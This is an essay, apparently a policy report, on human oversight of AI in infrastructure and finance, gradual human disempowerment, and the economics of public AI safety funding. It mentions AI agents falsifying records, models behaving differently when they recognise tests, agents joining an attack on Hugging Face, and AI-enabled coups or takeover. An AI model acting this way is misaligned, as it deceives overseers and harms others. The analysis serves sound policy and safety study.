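Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners covers most steps in human oversight of AI. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, and that operators should limit AI's active control of it without a human in the loop. They also want operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI systems, include AI failure in their incident procedures, and maintain staff's manual skills. Contracts should give operators control over when AI features can be turned off, and suppliers should disclose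 signs that their AI can give improper advice. The agencies note that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires.

One of their own examples, a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator breakdowns 30 days ahead, shows how easily a plan can omit an oversight failure. The only risk it lists under oversight failures is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed breakdown would be worse, particularly if the maintenance crew had stopped doing its own inspections because it trusted the forecast.

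Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The article doesn't address how to keep these services running after the AI is stopped.

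These duties will also take effect later than lawmakers first planned. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems of this kind and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A water company that installs a new controller in early 2027 could run it for most of a year before the oversight duty applies.

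The most recent warning is in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee writes that recent incidents show how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It says that advances in frontier AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and tying firms together through common technologies and providers. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

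In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a survey that gives an idea of how much authority these firms give AI agents. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey use agents to support decisions that remain under human control. In answer to another question, 46% reported having agents that act within defined restrictions, 22% conditionally autonomous agents and 2% broadly autonomous ones. The figures cover 105 firms, not the whole sector. If those firms are typical, finance depends heavily on the quality of human review, which the survey figures don't measure.

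*VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in clinical trials, treats human review as a safeguard that can itself fail, so its timing and effectiveness need direct testing. An electricity company could test its own staff by planting known errors in a simulator, as the programming study did, and recording how many they catch. It could then replace the made-up share of missed errors in the invented example with a measured one.

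### Attacks are a separate problem

Foresight teams that assume AI stays under control will still consider attacks on infrastructure by people using AI, because these are misuse and already in the news. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services offline at the work and pensions ministry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

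British financial regulators have already responded by opening a joint consultation in November on guidance for resisting such attacks, as the law firm A&O Shearman describes in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). A ministry can support such efforts without asking whether its own systems work as intended.

Misuse and oversight failure can occur in the same incident. The attack is misuse, and failing to correct a wrong account of it is an oversight failure. A&O Shearman notes that firms have begun to use AI tools to speed up their investigations, and that mistakes in the output can end up in risk assessments and reports to regulators unless people who know the systems check it carefully.

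### Policies that lose their reason

Four policies depend on taking oversight failure seriously. A plan that assumes AI stays under control may include a version of each for other reasons, but usually without the part that deals with AI.

Manual fallback is the clearest case. Hospitals and power companies already prepare for outages and cyberattacks, which helps if an AI system has to be shut down. But outage plans take effect when systems visibly stop working, and a failing AI system may keep producing confident and plausible recommendations. Staff therefore also need a rule for abandoning a system that still appears to work, and regular practice in doing so. A company could practice by running one shift a month without the AI and accepting worse service that day, but a plan that assumes the AI stays under control gives it no reason to take on that yearly expense.

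Scenarios in which AI stays under control assume that everyone can disconnect it, so they don't examine whether that is true. In practice, a supplier may host the model abroad, and the product may not work without it. Disconnection can also do harm. The industry body UK Finance warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. A regulator should therefore want evidence of a working fallback before it relies on a right to switch a system off.

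Incident reporting would show whether a control room is closer to 0.2 missed errors a shift or to 100. Reports have to include near misses, because most errors in a well-designed plant do no visible damage. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. A government that assumes people catch the errors will probably require reports only for cyberattacks, and so learn much more about its attackers than about its own systems.

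Limits on shared dependence have the largest drawbacks of the four and are the easiest to argue against. Suppose the best model fails in 1% of months and the second-best in 2%. If a regulator made five of the ten operators switch to the second-best model, the average number of failures a month would rise from 0.1 to 0.15. Assuming the two models have no faults in common, the chance that all ten operators fail together would drop from 1% to 0.02%, but the chance that at least five fail together would rise from 1% to about 3%. The switch is therefore worth making only if five working operators can cover for the other five for a while, which may be possible for a power grid but is much less likely for ten separate water systems.

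## Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over what happens in their country, until they have little say. It might happen even if every water company, bank and hospital had AI that did what managers wanted, staff who caught its rare mistakes, and crews who could run the service by hand. It can happen without an accident, a rogue agent or anyone intending it.

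Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They contrast this gradual process with the sudden takeover that AI safety researchers usually discuss, but reach an almost equally grim conclusion, that people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that large social systems serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems have also depended on people. Firms needed workers, governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and songs, religions and political ideas could spread only through human minds.

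Employers and rulers have always depended on other people's work and cooperation, which makes this dependence easy to overlook. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a ruler who despises his subjects still wants to avoid a general strike.

AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on human workers. Earlier machines took over certain kinds of work and left people to do others, but AI may come to compete with people at nearly every kind of cognitive work, which would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move to. Nobody has to plan this change, because each organisation gains by replacing people. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, requires teams to prove that AI can't do a job before they hire a person for it, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. A competitor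 that kept hiring people for jobs AI could do would pay more for the same work. Governments are under similar pressure, especially in defence, where an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

AI would also make organisations better at whatever already earns them money, including things that harm people. Today, a website that profits from outrage depends on writers and editors, some of whom refuse to produce the worst material.

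Losses in one area then make losses in the others harder to correct. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend some of its savings on lobbying for laws that favour automation. Voters who want to resist those laws have to organise, but they may get their news from AI-generated content that the same company sells. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, summarises their political outcome as an effective state governed by AI, with no mechanisms for democratic participation. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues think people might not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

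The argument about culture has persuaded some readers who have doubts about the rest. The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls it a great point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A movement that persuaded all its members to stop working would soon have run out of food and lost its members. Once AI does the work, a society could prosper while its dominant ideas harmed the people who held them.

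### What a state loses when it stops taxing wages

A hypothetical state has yearly revenue of 100 units, 50 from taxes on wages and 50 from company profits and other sources. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work and revenue is still 100, but only 10 comes from taxes on wages. The table uses invented figures to show how three events would affect the budget in each period.

| | Wages provide half of revenue | Wages provide a tenth |
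|---|---|---|
| A strike or emigration cuts total wages by a tenth | −5 | −1 |
| A school programme costs 4 and raises wages by a tenth | +1 | −3 |
| A new law raises the other revenue by a tenth and cuts wages by a tenth | 0 | +8 |

In the first period, a finance minister who cared nothing for children would still want the school programme, because it brings in 5 units of tax and costs 4. Later it brings in only 1. A law might also let companies train AI on recordings of their employees' work without paying the employees for the recordings. At first the finance ministry has no stake in this law, because it would gain 5 and lose 5. Twenty years later it would gain 9 and lose 1, so it has reason to support the law. By then strikers have also lost most of their leverage over the budget, and probably over their employers, who can give the work to AI.

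A real state in this position might be far richer. If its revenue had tripled to 300 units and wages still provided a tenth of that, the school programme would bring in 3 units and cost 4. The government could easily afford it, but would no longer profit from it. The children's schooling would then depend on the goodwill of politicians or on their fear of losing an election.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to answer to taxpayers. The comparison supports their case only in part. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of a financial motive, at least if they exist beforehand. But the Norwegian state still needed its teachers, police officers and civil servants, because oil didn't replace them.

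A state's need for people to carry out its orders matters as much as its need for their taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak an illegal order to the press. The Centre for Future Generations warns that developers could build AI workforces with "singular loyalty", which might make coups possible even in established democracies. The danger here comes from obedient AI, because the better it follows orders, the fewer people a usurper has to persuade.

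### Why control of each system isn't enough

In the invented state, every ministry and company uses AI that does what it's told, and each can switch off its own. Of the three meanings of "controllable", only human decision-making is missing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed the goals its owner gave it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi expects this outcome even if developers solve alignment to a given user and developer, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power. He thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards, though nobody has observed such a situation.

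Switching AI systems off also gets harder, even when it remains technically possible. A bank that turned off its AI while its rivals kept theirs would lose customers within weeks. A government could order all banks to turn off their AI together, but it would have to be willing to do so, and the country would need enough trained people to run the banks without AI.

People might not notice their loss of influence, because the institutions could look the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, while their real influence disappeared. For example, parliament would still meet and ministers would still sign documents.

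The Government Office for Science describes something close to this in Transformation Economy, the British scenario in which AI generally acts as intended but displaces many workers. In that scenario, people keep final approval of strategic decisions but override AI less and less. The office writes in its outlook to 2040 that "even if systems remain secure, humans will likely become increasingly disempowered" as they delegate more key decisions.

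However, the scores don't reflect this warning. Transformation Economy gets 4 out of 5 for Security and 5 for Adoption, a scale that rises as organisations give AI more access and autonomy. An official who looked only at the chart would see secure systems and very high take-up. So a team that added an axis for control to its grid could still miss gradual disempowerment.

### How a forecast of job loss hides the risk

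Foresight reports that predict mass unemployment usually treat it as a loss of income and recommend ways to replace that income. They can therefore miss gradual disempowerment, even though it also begins with AI doing people's work.

If AI takes over the job of a port worker who earns 30,000 a year and the government pays her the same amount instead, her income doesn't change, but she loses bargaining power. She and her colleagues could once close the port by striking, and the government had to take that into account when it wrote the labour laws. If a later government cuts the payment to 20,000, she can protest and vote, but she can't strike. Retraining would restore her bargaining power only if it led to work that somebody still needed a person to do.

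Even work that sets out to model the risk can reduce it to income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks catastrophes into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Its flowchart, based on a scenario of gradual disempowerment, ends with people who can't afford to survive. The paper then says that much of the work of reducing the risk would have to be managing AI's integration into society and meeting people's needs. A government could do both well and still end up like the invented state, with comfortable citizens who have little influence.

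The Government Office for Science comes closer to addressing gradual disempowerment. It notes that wage taxes fall and welfare costs rise in Transformation Economy, and describes the current social contract as people contributing labour in exchange for resources. If that contract ends, it suggests, society may need a new one. A department could next ask what people would be able to offer, or refuse, under the new contract.

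### Objections

One common objection is that people will own shares in the companies that profit from AI. Many workers in rich countries have a pension or an index fund that holds a small share of every large listed company. If AI makes these companies vastly more profitable, those workers could live on dividends after their wages disappear.

People with no savings would gain nothing, however, and even savers may end up with a smaller share of the wealth. Suppose a family's fund holds a millionth of all the company shares in a country, which are worth 100 billion in total. Ten years later the same companies are worth 200 billion, but new private firms that the fund can't buy are worth 800 billion. The family is twice as rich, but its share of the total is a fifth of what it was. Something similar happened to England's landowners, who dominated Parliament when industry began to grow. Those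 with coal or city land did well, but much of the new wealth went to manufacturers and merchants. Kulveit and colleagues expect that even the owners of AI could eventually lose power, because an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind one who left the decisions to AI.

Firms also need customers, which might force the economy to keep serving ordinary people. Two of the British scenarios differ on this. In Transformation Economy, unemployment and lower wages reduce spending so much that they almost cancel the growth AI would have brought. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing while millions of people have less to spend. Both are imagined, but Take-Off illustrates how companies could in principle do well by selling to the rich and to each other.

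Votes are a better defence, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. The government of the invented state still has to win elections, and the law that cuts wages would hurt a large majority of its voters. Votes could be enough if elections remain fair and the civil service carries out what the winners decide. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these conditions would last once AI shaped public debate and did most of the state's work. Voters' control is already limited, as a sceptic could point out. A majority that wanted one company to close one data centre couldn't reliably make it happen, because courts and property law protect the company. But today's majority can usually change the law if it cares enough and waits long enough, and gradual disempowerment would take away that ability too.

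Some people hope that AI itself will protect its users. If everyone had a loyal and wise assistant, it could explain a new law, warn its user about the consequences and even help thousands of strangers organise a campaign. This would help, since organising is very hard for ordinary people. But an assistant that correctly told its user that their country was heading for disempowerment couldn't make other citizens act. Companies and ministries would have assistants too, probably more powerful ones. And people who left politics to their assistants would be delegating another kind of decision to AI.

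The UN panel's comparison of the jobs of 1945 and 2018 also gives some reason to expect new jobs. People may also prefer dealing with other people. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90% of participants preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice as better. In the Office's scenario, new roles grow up around manual skill, physical presence and human contact, but only half of the displaced workers find new employment, often for less money. Low pay doesn't necessarily mean low influence, though. If AI ran the offices but hospitals and care homes still needed people, a strike by carers could put more pressure on a government than a strike by accountants does today.

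All these replies assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for assuming, openly or not, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. In Slow Burn, the British scenario in which progress stalls, skilled people are still better than AI at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements. Firms and ministries still need them, so most of the argument wouldn't apply until progress resumed.

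Another reader, commenting on the forum post that introduced *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted the concern but asked for more concrete scenarios and more support for the empirical claims, citing the discussion of rentier states as one place where the paper offers some. The request seems fair. The paper identifies a pressure that probably exists already, but it doesn't show how strong that pressure is compared with elections, unions and habit, or that the resulting loss of human influence would be permanent.

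### Models and measurements

Attempts to make the idea precise have begun with single people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who repeatedly takes advice from an AI system, which the paper calls an oracle. Its index is a subtraction:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can now expect to achieve

The index has three parts. One measures how far the person has moved into a worse position, and another how much the AI's influence has reduced what they can secure by their own choices. The model values both by the goals the person had at the start, then subtracts a credit for any good the AI adviser does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these parts are 1, 3 and 4. The index is 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, so the person is apparently no worse off. But if the adviser's owner changed it or raised the price beyond the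 person's means, the credit would disappear and the index would rise to 4. A country with excellent AI-run services could be in the same position, with satisfied citizens who could no longer manage without them.

The result depends on the paper's assumptions about how advice affects people, and the model leaves out the possibility that the AI changes what the person wants. For whole societies, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It separately estimates how likely a loss of agency is to be permanent, which is useful because a country's people can lose influence for a decade and then regain it. But using the scale requires deciding which kinds of influence count and whose interests matter, and a single number can't show how influence is distributed. A country where everyone has moderate influence could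 score the same as one where a few people have nearly all of it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest study of real users so far, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions, for example when a user sends a partner a message that the AI wrote in full. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time. Users also tended to rate such conversations more highly, so a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings might make the problem worse.

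The study also suggests how individual cases could add up. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they'll probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they're faster, and their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, a growing share of important work will reflect those values less well, even though a person took part in all of it. The study doesn't treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself, so a count of delegated tasks would be a poor measure of disempowerment.

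Most of the available figures measure how much AI does by itself. The AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 public tools that let AI act on outside services and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. According to the Government Office for Science, the institute found that new finance tools increasingly let AI complete transfers and trades by itself between December 2024 and July 2025. The office also cites Anthropic's finding that 79% of conversations with its programming tool were automation, in which the AI does the task, and 21% were augmentation, in which it helps a person do it. Neither finding shows who decided what to trade or which program to write.

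Labour's share of national income is a better-established measure. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% of GDP in the United States, using data that are now a few years old. But bargaining power and pay can move in opposite directions. If the economy grew fivefold while labour's share fell from 60% to 15%, total wages would rise by a quarter, from 60 units to 75. Workers would be richer but have a much smaller part in the economy. The share could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions or higher rents, so statisticians would have to separate out those causes before anyone could use it as a warning sign.

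Researchers still lack an agreed definition of gradual disempowerment to measure against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that they need a formal framework defining it, even for military AI alone. The paper suggests that long-term studies of the same institutions might then detect disempowerment before its worst effects.

### Policies to keep human influence

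Better statistics would be the cheapest policy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest reporting AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and tracking how much of a country's culture and government work AI produces. A ministry could also publish how often its officials override AI recommendations, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the AI's error rate. If the override rate falls from 8% to 1%, officials may be catching every error if the AI's error rate has fallen by the same amount, but they are missing at least seven errors out of eight if the AI is still wrong 8% of the time. The ministry would therefore need an independent check of a sample of decisions to estimate the error rate.

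Limits on delegation would go further. The paper proposes mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI's autonomy in some fields, and restrictions on its ownership of assets. A rule that only requires a human signature would achieve little. If a welfare office had 100 officials to decide 50,000 claims a year, each official would have more than three hours per claim. If AI prepared the decisions and the office kept only five officials, each would have about ten minutes per claim. The office would still comply with the rule, but AI would make most of the decisions. A useful law would set a maximum number of cases per official and give officials the staff and authority to investigate the AI's reasoning.

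Such a law is expensive. In this example it would preserve up to 95 salaries, and claimants might wait longer for their money. It makes most sense for decisions where a person's refusal protects everyone else, such as the use of force against citizens. A government would also have to pass it early because, as in the invented state, a treasury has less reason to pay for human clerks, teachers or soldiers as it depends less on people.

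Wider ownership of AI companies would replace some of the income and perhaps some of the power that people lose with their jobs, but much depends on who holds the shares. If a public fund owns them and parliament sets a yearly payment, citizens depend on parliament, and the state lives on rents like an oil exporter. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same problem with redistribution in general. It moves the burden from the economy to the state, so it works only while the state still serves people. A tax on AI profits has this weakness too.

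A government could instead give each citizen shares in their own name, with voting rights. Taking the shares away would mean expropriating millions of people, which is harder to do quietly than cutting a payment in the budget. But people in debt would sell their shares to richer people unless the law stopped them, and a ban on selling would make the shares less useful in an emergency. Voting rights would give owners real influence only if they could understand what the companies were doing or had advisers independent of the companies.

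Schools could also teach people to use AI without handing over their judgement. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares the goals of one such curriculum with the harms described in *Who's in Charge?*. The goals best match the harms of distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, and do less for people who become attached to an AI or treat it as an authority. The paper made this comparison after the curriculum existed, and acknowledges the risk of seeing a fit in hindsight. Even if the lessons worked, they would help citizens weigh a chatbot's advice about a law without giving them more power over whether the law passes.

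## Public funding for safety research

Research on keeping AI systems under control produces knowledge that anyone can use. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to catch agents that falsify their records, every developer can copy it, and people who never use AI become a little safer too. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Markets supply too little of these goods because whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit.

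Suppose, with invented figures, that a research project costs 10 million and would reduce the expected harm from AI by 100 million across a country. Four companies are racing to build the best model, and each would suffer 5 million of that harm. No company will pay 10 million to save itself 5 million. Together they would save 20 million, enough to cover the cost, but each does best if the other three pay. The project would also take researchers away from work on the next model. If the government pays, the country is 90 million better off.

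Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, sees the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes the sensible choice for themselves and all end up worse off. As he told Gilson (2026), each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it should keep racing.

Countries are also tempted to let others pay. Judith Chevalier's comment on Jones's work, *Existential AI risk* (2025), compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten everyone. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all the world's asteroid defence. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back its own AI industry gives up income immediately.

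### What remains if planners assume control

If AI always stays under control, the project in the example prevents no harm, so there is no market failure for the government to correct. Other research is still worthwhile. Companies can mostly recover the cost of reliability research from their customers, since a product that makes fewer mistakes sells better. Research on bias and cybersecurity has a stronger case for public funding, because a job applicant rejected by a biased system isn't the developer's customer, and a weakness in one firm's software can let attackers into many other firms.

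In February 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias. In March the institute opened a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000. According to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the fund's priorities include protecting critical systems from failure, preventing misuse, and giving people reliable ways to monitor autonomous systems and intervene. DSIT would have little reason to include the last of these if it assumed that AI would stay under control.

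The rest of the programme would make systems more accurate, fairer and harder to hack. But bias researchers compare decisions across groups of people, and security researchers usually look for ways an outsider could break in. Neither would ordinarily study whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, how to stop a thousand agents at once, or why OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

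The department also justified the fund by saying it would raise public confidence and so speed up adoption. That reason holds even if AI is assumed to stay under control, but it suits safety research poorly. If a project found that nobody could properly oversee a popular product, the finding would lower confidence, and the project would look like a failure.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

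Jones has built two models of the choice between the benefits of AI and its dangers. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how long a society should use a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Consumption grows at a rate g for each year of use, and each year carries a probability δ (delta) of extinction. People should continue until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption per person = g ÷ δ

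In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Using AI is worthwhile while this ratio is below the growth rate it brings divided by its yearly risk. If AI brings 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk, the limit is 10, so using it is worthwhile until the ratio has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, the limit is 5, and society should stop at once.

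The left side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The results for a 1% yearly risk differ enormously:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
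| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In another version, the risk comes only once, when society adopts the technology. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept up to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". He leaves safety research out of this model, though he notes that waiting for it to lower the risk might be best. Setting δ to zero removes the dilemma, because the right side of the rule then has no limit and people should use AI forever, however little growth it brings.

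### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they have together paid $10 million to save one life on average. For a 1% risk of death, each person should therefore be willing to pay

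1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's income. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the risk might materialise, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. That would be the price of removing the whole risk, however, and research may remove only some of it. Jones therefore adds a term for effectiveness:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

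The 0.01 means that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. The multiplication is correct, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

Jones's full model, which has more variables, uses a baseline risk of extinction of 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one figure at a time gives results from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5%, if people also value a future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65%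 of the runs and zero in a third.

Those zeros follow a simple rule. Spending isn't worthwhile if

effectiveness × willingness to pay < 1

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, times the number of years, and willingness to pay is a multiple of a year's GDP. At the baseline this is 5 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and the best budget would be zero. On these figures the break-even probability is about a third of 1%. With no risk at all the product is zero, whether a life is worth $10 million or $10 billion.

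Jones considers both the danger that a person uses AI to make something like a supervirus and the danger that an AI system is itself the threat. Assuming that AI stays under control removes only the second. He doesn't divide the 1% risk between them, but if each made up half, 0.5% would remain and his model would still recommend spending 8.3% of GDP, all of it on measures against misuse. If misuse made up only a fifth, the remaining 0.2% would fall below break-even and justify no spending. Nobody has measured the split, so the assumption could either shift the whole budget to misuse or eliminate it.

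### Doubts about the inputs

The larger percentages have a problem because the March 2025 version of Jones's paper seems to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Jones puts the willingness to pay for removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. His baseline plan costs 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, and removes only two-thirds of that risk. With all ten years' costs included, the first dollar buys about 40 cents of benefit, and the best budget at the baseline is zero.

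Spending would become worthwhile again if the risk were above roughly 2.4%. The median AI researcher in a survey that Jones cites put it higher than that, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. The same correction cuts the simple formula's 1.8% to about 0.18% a year, still more than $50 billion.

Economists also disagree about the other inputs. Chevalier questions Jones's value of life by calculating the value implied by US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses after allowing for the ten-year wait. A value that low would reduce the 3 in Jones's rule to 0.3, and recommended spending to zero, even without correcting the cost. Chevalier thinks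 voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities, so she doesn't conclude that governments are spending the right amount. She accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts the probability estimates. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he warns that overconfidence and question framing can distort expert surveys, and he quotes critics who think the best-known survey starts from the perspective of people worried about extinction. He also asks about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or concentrated political power. A calculation based on deaths would put no value on preventing gradual disempowerment.

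The weakest input is the estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. Nobody knows what a year's GDP would achieve, and no government is about to spend it. A smaller increase is easier to assess. Raising the budget of the American centre for AI standards and testing from about $10 million a year to the British level of about $80 million would cost $700 million over a decade. At $10 million per life, this would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in five million. At Chevalier's asteroid value, the reduction would have to be one in 360,000. Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss deserves suspicion, as in the case of the invented ministry, but here the risk itself isn't tiny. If the risk is 1%, lowering it by one in five million means cutting it by about one part in 50,000.

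### What governments spend

The British institute has the larger of the two main public budgets for this work. DSIT's research plans give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million without stating a period. If the institute spends it over the same four years, its budget will rise to £90 million a year. The Associated Press (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's £60 million. Canada launched an institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

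Governments spend much more on using AI than on studying how to control it:

| Public programme | Budget | Would its purpose survive the controllability assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | About $10 million a year | In part |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million | In part |
| UK biosecurity initiative | £165 million | Yes |
| UK cyber defence projects | £130 million | Yes |
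| UK research council funding for AI | £1.6 billion over four years | Mostly |
| US Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Yes |

The figure for the research councils comes from the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science in 278 projects. The mission's funding would run the American centre for 500 years. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding will probably fall in 2027, so American safety researchers may also find it harder to get money from general science budgets.

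These sums are small compared with the industry's spending. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* gives Anthropic's operating expenses last year as more than $12 billion, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the American centre's yearly budget in a little over seven hours and the British institute's in about two and a half days. The company's expenses include its own safety research, so the comparison shows the scale of one developer's work but doesn't measure society's total spending on safety. When he discussed Jones's paper, Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. Jones's minimum for safety is also 1% of GDP, which he now puts at more than $310 billion a year.

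One of his suggestions for raising the money is a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. The tax would make the companies in the race pay for some of the research that none of them wants to fund alone.

### Objections to spending more

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training chatbots on human feedback began partly as a way to make systems follow people's intentions, and it made them useful enough to sell to millions of people. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development. Safety work can also backfire, as OpenAI's training data against prompt injection may have done.

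A funder can reduce this danger by asking whether a company would pay for the result. If it would, the research probably improves the product, and public money adds little. The METR and Redwood investigation of the July attack is different, because its findings don't obviously help anyone build a stronger model. A plan that assumes AI stays under control will tend to cut this kind of research and keep the kind that speeds up capabilities.

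Others doubt that more money is what the field needs. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000), feared that $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. The commenter pointed out that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse. The same investigation gives this objection some support, because a bigger budget would have paid for more readers but would not have secured OpenAI's permission to enter the building.

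Still, a warning about $100 billion has little bearing on a centre with $10 million. If the United States spent eight times as much, it would only match what Britain already spends. The British institute has tested AI agents and surveyed more than 1,000 AI tools, which suggests that a public body can use money on that scale, but doesn't show how much risk the spending removes.

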